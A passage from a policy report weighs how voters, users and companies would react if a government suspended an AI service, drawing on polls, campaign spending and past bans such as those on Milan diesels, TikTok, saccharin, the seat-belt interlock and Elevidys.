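The city also offered owners money to help replace their cars. Those who received it were no more likely than unaffected owners to switch to Lega. This is encouraging for governments that might compensate people for what they lose, but the evidence is weaker than for the ban itself. Owners had to apply, and those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Applications opened only weeks before the election, so many recipients had probably not been paid when they voted. Some could not yet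 apply, because the first round was only for people on low incomes.

### Lockdowns and power cuts

Voters do not always punish governments for taking things away. Covid lockdowns, for example, did not hurt incumbents at first. In a 2021 article in the *European Journal of Political Research*, Damien Bol and colleagues compared people in Western Europe who happened to answer a survey just before their country's first lockdown with those who answered just after. Those in the second group were more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president, and they trusted the government more.

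The lockdowns may not have caused the rise in trust. Dominik Schraff, in the same journal and year, examined trust in government in the Netherlands during March 2020. After accounting for the fact that trust was already rising, Schraff found that the lockdown had no effect. Trust instead rose with the number of infections, which suggests that frightened people were rallying behind whoever was in charge.

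Real votes also provide some evidence. In May 2020 the French government relaxed its lockdown sooner in some areas than in others, and the final round of local elections took place in June. In a 2022 article in *Economic Policy*, Tommaso Giommoni and Gabriel Loumeau compared towns on either side of the boundary between these areas. Incumbent mayors did better where the restrictions had been tighter. But the national government had imposed the restrictions, so voters may have rewarded their mayors for coping with them.

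Lockdowns differed from the Milan ban in ways that probably explain much of the contrast. Almost everyone had to stay at home, whereas the Milan ban affected only owners of particular cars. People could also see the danger in hospital reports every evening, and many governments paid workers who could not do their jobs. If a government suspended an AI model because of a secret estimate of its hacking abilities, the public would not see the danger, and the burden would be unequal. The danger would at least be visible if the suspension came during a wave of attacks on hospitals.

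Support may also wear off. In a 2022 *PNAS* article, Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues analyzed surveys of more than 49,000 people in eight Western countries, taken between September 2020 and July 2021. People found it harder to keep following pandemic restrictions as time passed and as the rules became stricter, but easier when more people were dying. Those who grew tired of the restrictions became more discontented with politics and more sympathetic to protests. If an AI suspension followed the same course, a government would find it hardest to keep the service off after several quiet weeks, when the danger had faded from the news.

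California's power cuts of 2019 are the nearest case to a precautionary shutdown. During dry, windy weather, electricity companies cut power to large areas so that their lines would not start wildfires. For a 2022 article in *Nature Energy*, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed people who had lost power and similar people nearby who had kept it. Those who had lost power mostly blamed the electricity company, not local, state or federal government. They were no less willing than their neighbours to pay for measures against wildfires.

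A government that suspended an AI model might likewise hope that people would blame the company, since users would see an error message from it. However, California's electricity companies decided to cut the power themselves, and the largest, PG&E, was already notorious for starting fires. A minister who signs a suspension order is much easier to blame. The study also asked people whom they blamed but did not measure how they voted.

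### How many votes a suspension could cost

A large effect on the people who lose something can be a small effect on an election. The basic sum is:

vote share lost = share of voters affected × fall in their chance of voting for the government

In Milan, the banned Euro 4 diesels were about 5% of registered vehicles. If 5% of voters each became 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, the party's citywide vote share would rise by about 0.7 points. All the banned types together made up 17% of vehicles. If their owners reacted the same way, Lega would gain 2.3 points, or less once people without cars are counted.

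The same calculation gives a rough range for an AI suspension in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults use chatbots every day. AInauten's summary of the survey, *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*, reports that 44% have used ChatGPT and 6% Claude. The shares in the table come from these sources, but using them to represent affected voters is an assumption, as are the changes in those voters' choices.

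| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | One company's service, for three weeks | Every major chatbot, for months before an election |
| Share of voters affected | 6%, the share of adults who have used Claude | 25%, the share who use chatbots daily |
| Fall in their chance of voting for the government | 1 point, a guess | 13.5 points, the size of the Milan shift |
| Vote share lost | 0.06 points | 3.4 points |

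Donald Trump won the national popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 points. A loss of 3.4 points would decide many elections, while a loss of 0.06 points would rarely matter. Even the 0.06 figure may be too high, because most of the 6% could switch to another chatbot. If all the lost voters went to the main rival, the gap between the two parties would change by twice the loss.

The high case probably overstates the danger to a government. It treats the Milan shift as a loss for the ruling party, although Sala's party did not clearly lose votes there. It also assumes that daily chatbot users would be as angry as people who had lost €3,750, but in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, half of users would have given up all AI tools for a month for about $11.

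The 12% of users in that survey who refused even $500 might be a better guide to intense anger. Since about three quarters of American adults have used AI, they would make up roughly 9% of adults. If they alone reacted as strongly as Milan's car owners, the government would lose 1.2 points. That is still enough to worry a government in a close race, but this estimate assumes a suspension of every AI tool, which no government has ordered.

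These calculations also leave out voters who approve of the suspension. In the high case, the government would break even if the other 75% of voters became 4.5 points more likely to support it. Colantone and colleagues did not measure such a gain in Milan, but they note that the mayor's party may have won votes from people who liked the cleaner air. For AI, the size of any gain depends on how many people want the government to intervene and whether they care enough for it to affect their vote.

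### What people tell pollsters

In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 81% of Americans said the government should have the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. Verasight interviewed 1,690 adults between June 18 and 29, while the US order was keeping Fable 5 offline, so a real case was in the news.

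People were much less sure whom to believe in that dispute. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half gave some other answer. An official who relied on the 81% might find that many of these people wanted better evidence before backing a particular order.

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, found even higher support for a shutdown in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, just before the order, and 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Among voters aged 18 to 34, 74% agreed.

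The off-switch question measured whether people agreed with a statement, and it didn't mention any downsides or who would control the switch. Respondents could agree because they wanted a switch to exist, without thinking that anyone should ever use it.

In other questions from the same survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% did when the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory safety standards as the alternative. Voters who seem to want a drastic measure may just want the government to act, and may prefer a milder measure if offered one. This suggests that graduated measures, such as disabling a model's hacking abilities, would keep more support than a complete suspension.

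Public concern has not faded since the order ended. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about half thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

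Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of respondents in the same poll disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. They quote a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that Trump opposed regulation. Not everyone who disapproved will have had that reason, but a government that left a dangerous model running could not count on the public being grateful that it was still available.

### Why support might not survive a suspension

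All these polls asked about powers or principles before most people had lost anything. Support can be much lower once a question mentions what people would lose. A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if their energy bills rose by $5 a month, and 12% if bills rose by $50. That poll asked about building a data centre, though, not about suspending a service.

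TikTok is a better comparison because millions of Americans were already using the Chinese-owned video app when politicians proposed to ban it. In March 2023, 50% of American adults supported a ban and 22% opposed it. Support fell to 38% that autumn and 32% in summer 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2024). Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) reports a survey of 5,123 adults in early 2025, in which 34% supported a ban, 32% opposed it and a third were unsure.

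In the 2025 survey, 12% of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users. Support may have fallen because more people had joined the app. *TikTok use grows as ban support falls* (2026), a news article on later Pew figures, reports that the share of adults using TikTok grew from 21% in 2021 to 37%.

But the growth in users is too small to explain the fall in support. If 12% of users and 45% of non-users support a ban, raising the share of adults who use the app from 20% to 37% lowers overall support only from 38% to 33%. Actual support fell by 16 points, and over a shorter period. Most of the change must have come from people changing their minds, including many who did not use TikTok and had nothing to lose from a ban.

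One reason may be that the danger came to seem less serious. The share of adults who saw TikTok as a threat to national security fell from 59% in May 2023 to 49% in early 2025. Among opponents of a ban, 61% told Pew Research Center that a lack of evidence that the app was a threat was a major reason for their view. More of them (74%) cited free speech, and 48% cited concern for people who relied on TikTok for income.

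Half the public backed a TikTok ban when the idea was new, but support shrank to a third before anyone had lost the app for more than a day. Most of the fall came before Congress passed the ban in April 2024. Support barely moved after the app briefly went dark in January 2025, and the president then put off enforcing the law, so the polling doesn't show that losing TikTok changed people's minds.

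The TikTok figures give a rough idea of how the 81% support in the Verasight poll might change. Suppose the government suspended every major chatbot, and support among daily users, who are a quarter of adults, fell to 12%, the level among TikTok users. If support among everyone else stayed at 81%, 64% of the public would still support the suspension. If it fell to 45%, the level among people who did not use TikTok, total support would be 37%. The government's majority would therefore depend mainly on whether people who had lost little or nothing still believed the danger was real.

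Public support for suspending an AI service may hold up better than support for the TikTok ban did, because many people already dislike how fast AI is developing. It could also fall further, since people use chatbots for work, while TikTok is mostly entertainment.

### Blocking a release is easier than withdrawing a service

Verasight asked about blocking the *release* of a risky system, so the 81% figure does not measure support for taking away one that people already use. Nobody relies on an unreleased model for their daily work, and its future users keep the tools they have and may not know what they are missing. When a government withdraws a service, specific people lose something they were using, and journalists can interview them.

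By Weaver's account of voters, it matters whether a government blocks a service or withdraws it later, even when both decisions leave people with the same tools. Suppose Alder 2 would save an accountant two hours a week. The accountant is likely to be angrier if the government withdraws Alder 2 a year after its release than if it blocks the release, because the accountant would be losing those hours rather than missing a gain. After a year of using it, the accountant may also have stopped practising the old method or taken on more clients.

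Release also makes it easier in some ways for a government to act, because officials can point to real victims and misuse. Before release, they may have only test results that the company disputes. Suspending a model after an attack that everyone has seen would probably be more popular than suspending it over any laboratory finding. Suspension is therefore politically hardest when many people use a model and it has not yet hurt anyone.

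In June 2026, the US government tried restricting AI models both after launch and before it. Its order against Fable 5 drew protests at home and abroad, whereas OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 before the public had used it, so there was no order to challenge. A government that expects voters to object has a strong reason to act before launch, but at that point it may know little about what the model will do once millions of people use it.

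## How users and companies resist a restriction

Users and companies can resist a restriction as soon as they hear about it, whereas voters have to wait for an election to punish a government. Users can complain to officials in large numbers, and companies can lobby, sue or fund an official's opponents. Officials may leave the service alone just because they expect this resistance.

### Politicians who defer before anyone lobbies

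Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, attribute this kind of deference to platform power, the political protection that a company gains because many consumers rely on its service. Political scientists had mostly studied the influence that businesses get from lobbying and campaign money, or from the fear that they will invest elsewhere and take jobs with them. Culpepper and Thelen thought neither could fully explain why politicians were so careful with the big internet companies. Google and Facebook employed relatively few people, and nobody expected them to stop investing in their platforms because of a new rule. Politicians were more afraid of angering voters by interfering with services that voters used every day.

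The theory applies only when customers both like a company and depend on it. People love Lego but can do without it. They depend on their electricity company, but few love it, so they want the government to keep it in check. Culpepper and Thelen argue that Amazon's customers depended on the company and also felt that it had freed them from trips to the shops, so they tended to side with it against regulators.

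The alliance between users and a company can break when users discover that the company's interests conflict with their own. After the public learned in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, 56% of Americans in one poll named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came next with 5%. California then passed a privacy law within a week of drafting it.

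It can also break when an issue makes people think as citizens rather than consumers. In the United States, Uber presented itself as the alternative to inefficient taxi monopolies. In Denmark, unions and taxi companies shifted the debate to whether Uber's drivers paid their taxes. A union's satirical videos, in which an Uber enthusiast learns how untaxed rides affect his mother-in-law's nursing home, drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

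A service's popularity also protects it less when its users can't vote for the officials in charge. City governments have been tougher on Airbnb, whose guests live elsewhere, than on Uber, whose passengers are mostly local. Popularity is also less likely to sway courts and independent regulators. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company in 2016.

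Culpepper and Thelen present these cases as illustrations, not as a systematic test.

### An AI service is a little like an electricity company

Chatbots fit part of the theory, because many people use them several times a day on their phones. But the public has less goodwill toward AI companies. In early 2018, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39% wanted the government to do it. In June 2026, Verasight found that more Americans trusted the government than trusted Anthropic to judge the safety of AI models. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but the second result suggests that people don't feel about AI companies as they once felt about Google.

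Switching between AI services is also easier than switching between social networks. People who leave a social network lose contact with friends who stay, but someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini mostly loses saved conversations and settings. A company whose users can easily switch should have less platform power, even if it has many users.

AI services may therefore be closer to electricity companies, which people rely on without much affection. If so, the theory implies that the public would welcome many rules for AI companies but oppose a suspension, just as people who dislike their electricity company don't want the government to cut off their power. Culpepper and Thelen similarly write that consumers could welcome regulation as long as it did not effectively shut down a platform. Graduated measures, such as disabling one dangerous capability, should meet much less resistance than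 a suspension.

Some of the earlier cases fit the theory. The Italian and South Korean authorities that acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek were independent regulators, which had less to fear from angry users than a minister would. The June 2026 order against Anthropic legally applied to foreign nationals, most of whom can't vote in American elections, though Americans also lost access. These cases are only weak support for the theory because few people depended on the services.

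AI companies also have more of the older kind of influence, which comes from investment, than Google and Facebook had in 2019, because they are paying for enormous data centres. An official who spared a large AI company might be trying to protect economic growth, but the decision would look the same as deference to users.

### What four user campaigns won

In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, supported a plan to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies to about 1% a year while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed passengers the long waits Uber said the cap would cause. It included a button for emailing the mayor and council, and Uber said users sent about 17,000 emails. The city dropped the cap within days and settled for a study and more data from the company.

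Uber's victory can't be credited to the emails alone, because the company also bought television advertisements, hired lobbyists and had the support of the state's governor. The victory was also temporary, since in August 2018 the council stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year. By then the number of these vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, so the delay was still worth a lot to Uber.

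London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, objecting to how the company reported serious crimes and vetted its drivers. Uber had about 3.5 million customers in the city. A petition to reverse the decision gained more than 500,000 signatures in about a day and eventually passed 850,000, but the authority did not back down.

Uber's cars stayed on the road because the law let the company operate while it appealed. In June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence with conditions, after Uber had changed its practices and accepted that the original refusal was justified. An AI company might not be allowed to keep operating while it appeals, as Anthropic found in June.

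TikTok's campaign went much worse. On March 7, 2024, as a House committee prepared to vote on a bill to ban the app unless its owner sold it, TikTok showed users a full-screen message urging them to call their representatives. Some offices received hundreds of calls, many from teenagers, and a few turned off their phones. The committee approved the bill 50–0 that afternoon, and the full House passed it 352–65 six days later.

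Several lawmakers said the calls had proved their point, since they feared that a Chinese-owned company could use the app to influence Americans. The bill already had strong support, so the campaign may not have lost TikTok many votes, but it did not win the votes TikTok needed. A Good Authority interview with Thelen describes how Google also used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. An AI company could repeat TikTok's mistake. If officials feared that a chatbot was manipulating people, a plea from the company inside the app would probably alarm them further.

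The fourth campaign was against a company, OpenAI. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

At the end of January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but new protests did not stop the retirement. By then several families were suing OpenAI over suicides to which they said GPT-4o had contributed. The first protest had kept the model available for about six months, but OpenAI could restore it cheaply and did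 not want to lose subscribers. A government that had withdrawn a model because it was dangerous could not concede so easily.

Uber's users in New York had the best result, but they also had the most favourable conditions. Elected politicians made the decision, the harm was traffic, and the company had weeks to organise before a vote. An emergency restriction leaves little time to organise. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's users learned of the order as they lost access. User campaigns are therefore more likely to affect how long an emergency order lasts than whether officials issue it, unless officials hold back because they expect a campaign.

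### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies have also built influence in more traditional ways, through lobbying and political donations. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical report by a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the November midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

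AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the spending came from two networks that want different laws. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

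The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic had given it $20 million by March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Amodei gave $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The table lists some of the contests where these networks spent the most or opposed each other. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

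| Contest | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Alabama 2nd district, House | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
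| Florida 25th district, House | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district, House | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st district, House | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |

Both networks' records looked much better before November. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

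Such records don't show how much influence the money had, because a group can support candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors copied, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks were similarly cautious by the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

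The defeats are hard to interpret too. Democrats did well in November, so many of the Republicans who received AI money might have lost anyway. In South Carolina the money may even have hurt Graham, because her opponent used it to call her "Data Center Darline".

### Whether the money changed a decision

Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, and his defeat looks like the industry's clearest success because he had co-written New York's law on advanced AI models. But money alone can't explain the result, since his supporters outspent the group by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which may not help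 companies that want less regulation.

The money could still deter politicians who never become a target. A senator who saw a super PAC spend $8 million against a colleague might decide not to support a shutdown bill. That threat is less credible after November, and some donors have lost interest. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million gift, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

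There is no public evidence that AI election spending has caused an official to issue, refuse or lift an emergency restriction. Most of the spending targeted future laws, and the US officials who would sign an order are appointed, not elected. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First did not prevent the June order, and it may have made the administration, which disliked regulation, more hostile.

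Better evidence would be an internal record showing that an official changed course after a donor called, or a comparison of votes by otherwise similar lawmakers who did and did not receive money from the AI industry. Congress has not yet voted on either shutdown bill, so that comparison is not yet possible for emergency powers.

### Companies don't all want the same thing

A suspended company can't count on support from the rest of the industry. Its business customers are its most natural allies, since their own work may stop, and in June many technology executives signed a letter against the order. But customers with a second supplier ready have less reason to get involved, and many businesses have reasons to want the danger dealt with. For example, a bank that uses a model in its fraud department may worry that criminals will use the same model to break into its accounts.

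Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that AI runs on, also have mixed interests. A suspension could leave some of their machines idle, but the largest providers sell access to several companies' models and can move customers from one to another. They also have their own networks to protect. Amazon is a cloud provider and a large investor in Anthropic, yet its warning set off the June order.

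Rivals can gain customers from a suspension, but officials might later use the same power against them. Suppose a rival would earn $40 million more if the government suspended Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, but would lose $500 million if the government later suspended the rival's service. Supporting the order is profitable only if the precedent raises the rival's chance of suspension by less than 8 percentage points. If the jailbreak that worked on Alder 2 also works on the rival's model, that chance could rise by much more, and the rival would do better to stay quiet or help Alder fix the problem.

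These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Google employees might sign a letter defending a competitor. A rival has far more to fear from an order that covers every model with a certain ability than from one that officials justify by a single company's carelessness.

### The company that asked for a blocking power

Two days before the June order, Amodei published an essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for this kind of power. He wanted outside auditors to test frontier models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates AI research. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Axios reported that he also wanted the government to be able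 to reverse deployments, which would cover models that people already use.

Dario Amodei compared the proposed power to the government's authority to ground unsafe aircraft. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) described the proposal as far more aggressive than most others. Amodei wanted officials to use the power only for the four dangers, and he wanted the law to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

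Anthropic could object without hypocrisy when the government blocked its models the same week, because the June order did not follow the process that Amodei had proposed. The order rested on no published outside assessment. A company can support a power and oppose a particular use of it, much as an airline can support safety inspections and dispute the grounding of one of its planes.

Self-interest could still explain some of the proposal. Anthropic already spends heavily on testing, so mandatory audits would cost it less, relative to its size, than they would cost a small competitor. A company that expects its own models to pass also gives up little by asking for a blocking power. Neither motive makes the proposal wrong, but officials should not assume that a company will cooperate when they use the power just because it asked for it.

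### The harm a suspension can do

Companies have an interest in exaggerating the harm from a suspension, but some of their arguments are good. The best is that a suspension also takes the AI away from people who use it to defend computer networks. Suppose hospital security teams fix 1,000 software flaws a month with Alder 2 and could fix only 700 with Alder 1. An 18-day suspension of Alder 2 would delay about 180 fixes. If attackers can use a free model that is nearly as good, the suspension hinders them little and leaves them more flaws to exploit. But if only Alder 2 can carry out the attacks, suspending it could easily protect more hospitals than it exposes.

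How a restriction affects attackers and defenders depends on what each can switch to, and attackers often have more choice. A criminal can use stolen accounts or an unapproved foreign model, while a hospital has to follow its own security and privacy rules. This is why it mattered that, in Anthropic's tests, a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

A sudden stop could also hurt people who rely on AI for care. A clinic might lose its patient notes in the middle of the day, and a blind person might lose the app that reads out medicine labels. Someone in distress might find that the chatbot they talk to every night is gone. Nobody has good figures for how many people rely on AI in these ways, and a company that wants officials to take the harm seriously could provide them.

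Companies also argue that suspending an American model sends its users to Chinese competitors. This is more plausible for a long suspension of many models than for a short suspension of one. Any large American company could also make this argument against almost any restriction, however dangerous its model was.

The arguments about defence and care usually support narrower orders rather than leaving a model on for everyone. For example, officials could disable Alder 2's agent mode for personal accounts but keep it for vetted security teams. They did something similar when they restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations before the public got Fable 5 back.

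## Bans on products that people wanted to keep

No government is known to have suspended an AI service that the public had relied on for years. But American officials have restricted, or tried to restrict, other products against the wishes of their users. Five well-known cases are saccharin, the seat-belt interlock (a device that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up), TikTok, a gene therapy called Elevidys, and the Boeing 737 MAX. Only the order against the 737 MAX stayed fully in force until the manufacturer had dealt with the danger.

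### Saccharin

By 1977 saccharin was the only artificial sweetener Americans could buy, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had banned cyclamate. Under the "Delaney clause" of US food law, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. A Canadian study then found that saccharin itself, rather than an impurity in it, caused bladder tumours in rats. The FDA announced in March that it would ban saccharin, and Canada announced a ban the same day, according to American Heritage.

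The FDA estimated that saccharin could cause about 1,200 bladder cancers a year in the United States, if the rats were a good guide to people. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977) cited this estimate in defence of the ban. Americans were getting roughly 30,000 bladder cancers a year from all causes, so saccharin would have raised the total by about 4%, too little for anyone to notice. A consumer group that supported the ban argued that studies of people would probably miss any increase below 30 to 40%, according to *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984), a history based partly on interviews with officials and companies.

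The FDA weakened its own case by trying to prevent a panic. It told the public that it knew of no one harmed by saccharin in 80 years of use, and that a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. The press and the diet industry ridiculed the 800-can comparison. A trade group, the Calorie Control Council, spent nearly $1 million in less than a month, and its newspaper advertisements urged people to write to Congress. According to Time, two-thirds of the letters and calls to some congressional offices in a single week were about saccharin.

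Dieters and diabetics stood to lose diet drinks and sugar-free food. The company that made Sweet'N Low, a saccharin sweetener, could have lost 90% of its business and most of the 500 jobs at its New York plant. In April the FDA offered to keep saccharin on sale as a tablet or powder, which would have let people keep sweetening their own coffee. The Calorie Control Council kept calling the proposal a total ban.

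President Carter signed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* on November 23, 1977, about eight months after the FDA's announcement. The act barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin solely because of studies it already had, but allowed it to act on new ones. It also ordered more research and required a cancer warning on every product that contained saccharin. Congress kept extending the moratorium until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Food Engineering reported that Congress repealed the warning requirement in December 2000.

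### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, most American cars had seat belts, but most drivers did not wear them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) let carmakers choose between automatic protection, such as airbags, and a seat-belt interlock, according to *The Seat-Belt Story* (Center for Public Health Law, 2001). Nearly all chose the interlock, which became standard on 1974 models from August 15, 1973.

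According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), a car with a seat belt interlock started only if the driver sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. The required order was meant to stop drivers from knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them, as they had done to silence earlier warning buzzers. A 1975 roadside study by the researcher Leon Robertson found that drivers of cars with the interlock wore belts about twice as often as drivers of the previous year's models.

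The danger of driving was clear, since more than 56,000 people had died on American roads the year before, according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974). For drivers, the seat-belt interlock was little more than an irritation, but they encountered it every time they started the car, and a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could set it off. By March 1974 someone was already selling a device to defeat it, which NHTSA discussed in *FMVSS Interpretation* (Schneider, 1974), its reply to an inquiry from Congress. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor.

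Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, after 14 months. Its *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* forbade NHTSA to require an interlock, or even to accept one as a way of meeting its standards, and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. NHTSA then told a senator that none of its regulations stopped owners from disconnecting the interlocks they already had. The same act also made carmakers repair dangerous defects free of charge, so President Ford could sign it as a renewal of "our national commitment to the promotion of highway safety".

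In 2012 Congress relaxed the rule to let carmakers use interlocks, but NHTSA still can't require them. The U.S. Code preserves the earlier wording.

### TikTok

President Trump first ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's US operations in 2020. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to do so. App stores and hosting companies that continued to distribute or host TikTok after that date would face fines of up to $5,000 per user.

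The government feared that China could use TikTok to obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. Its evidence was partly classified and mostly about what China might do. In the appeals court, the government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It found the risk to 170 million users' data sufficient to justify the law and did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have been enough.

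TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of January 18, 2025. It came back about half a day later because Trump, who would take office on January 20, had promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google waited until February 13 to return the app to their stores.

The TikTok law allowed one delay of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump did not certify this and instead signed five successive orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The last one paused enforcement for 120 days, until January 23, 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The sale closed a day earlier, on January 22 (Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026), which was 368 days after the law's deadline.

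Three investors, Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX, each took 15% of the new company. ByteDance kept 19.9% (Schulze, 2026, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*), just under the 20% at which the law would have counted TikTok as foreign-controlled. The new company still licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, so people dispute whether the sale removed the danger of manipulation.

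TikTok's 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses (the company's own figures, reported in SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait*, 2026) stood to lose the app. Their calls to Congress in March 2024 did not stop the bill. The law's main weakness was that it depended on a president to enforce it, and Trump had campaigned that year on saving the app.

### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that almost always affects boys. It gradually destroys the muscles and often kills patients in their twenties or thirties. Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta, is a single infusion meant to supply a working version of a missing muscle protein. The FDA had fully approved it for patients who could still walk, but approval for those who couldn't depended on a further study.

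Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June 2025 its maker, Sarepta, stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. Then a 51-year-old man died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for a different disease. On July 18 the FDA asked but did not order the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for patients who could walk. The FDA said the company refused.

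Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) pointed out that the man had received a different product, at a different dose and made by a different process. The company still gave in three days after the FDA's request, saying it needed a good working relationship with the regulator (BioSpace, *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*). Shipments stopped on the evening of July 22.

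On July 28 the FDA said that patients who could walk could receive Elevidys again. It had concluded that the drug did not cause the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil, which became public after the request. But it did not explain why the three earlier deaths no longer justified a complete stop. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* suggests that opposition from patients played a part, and the FDA promised to keep listening to them. The agency let shipments resume without the new safety studies that officials were reportedly going to demand first.

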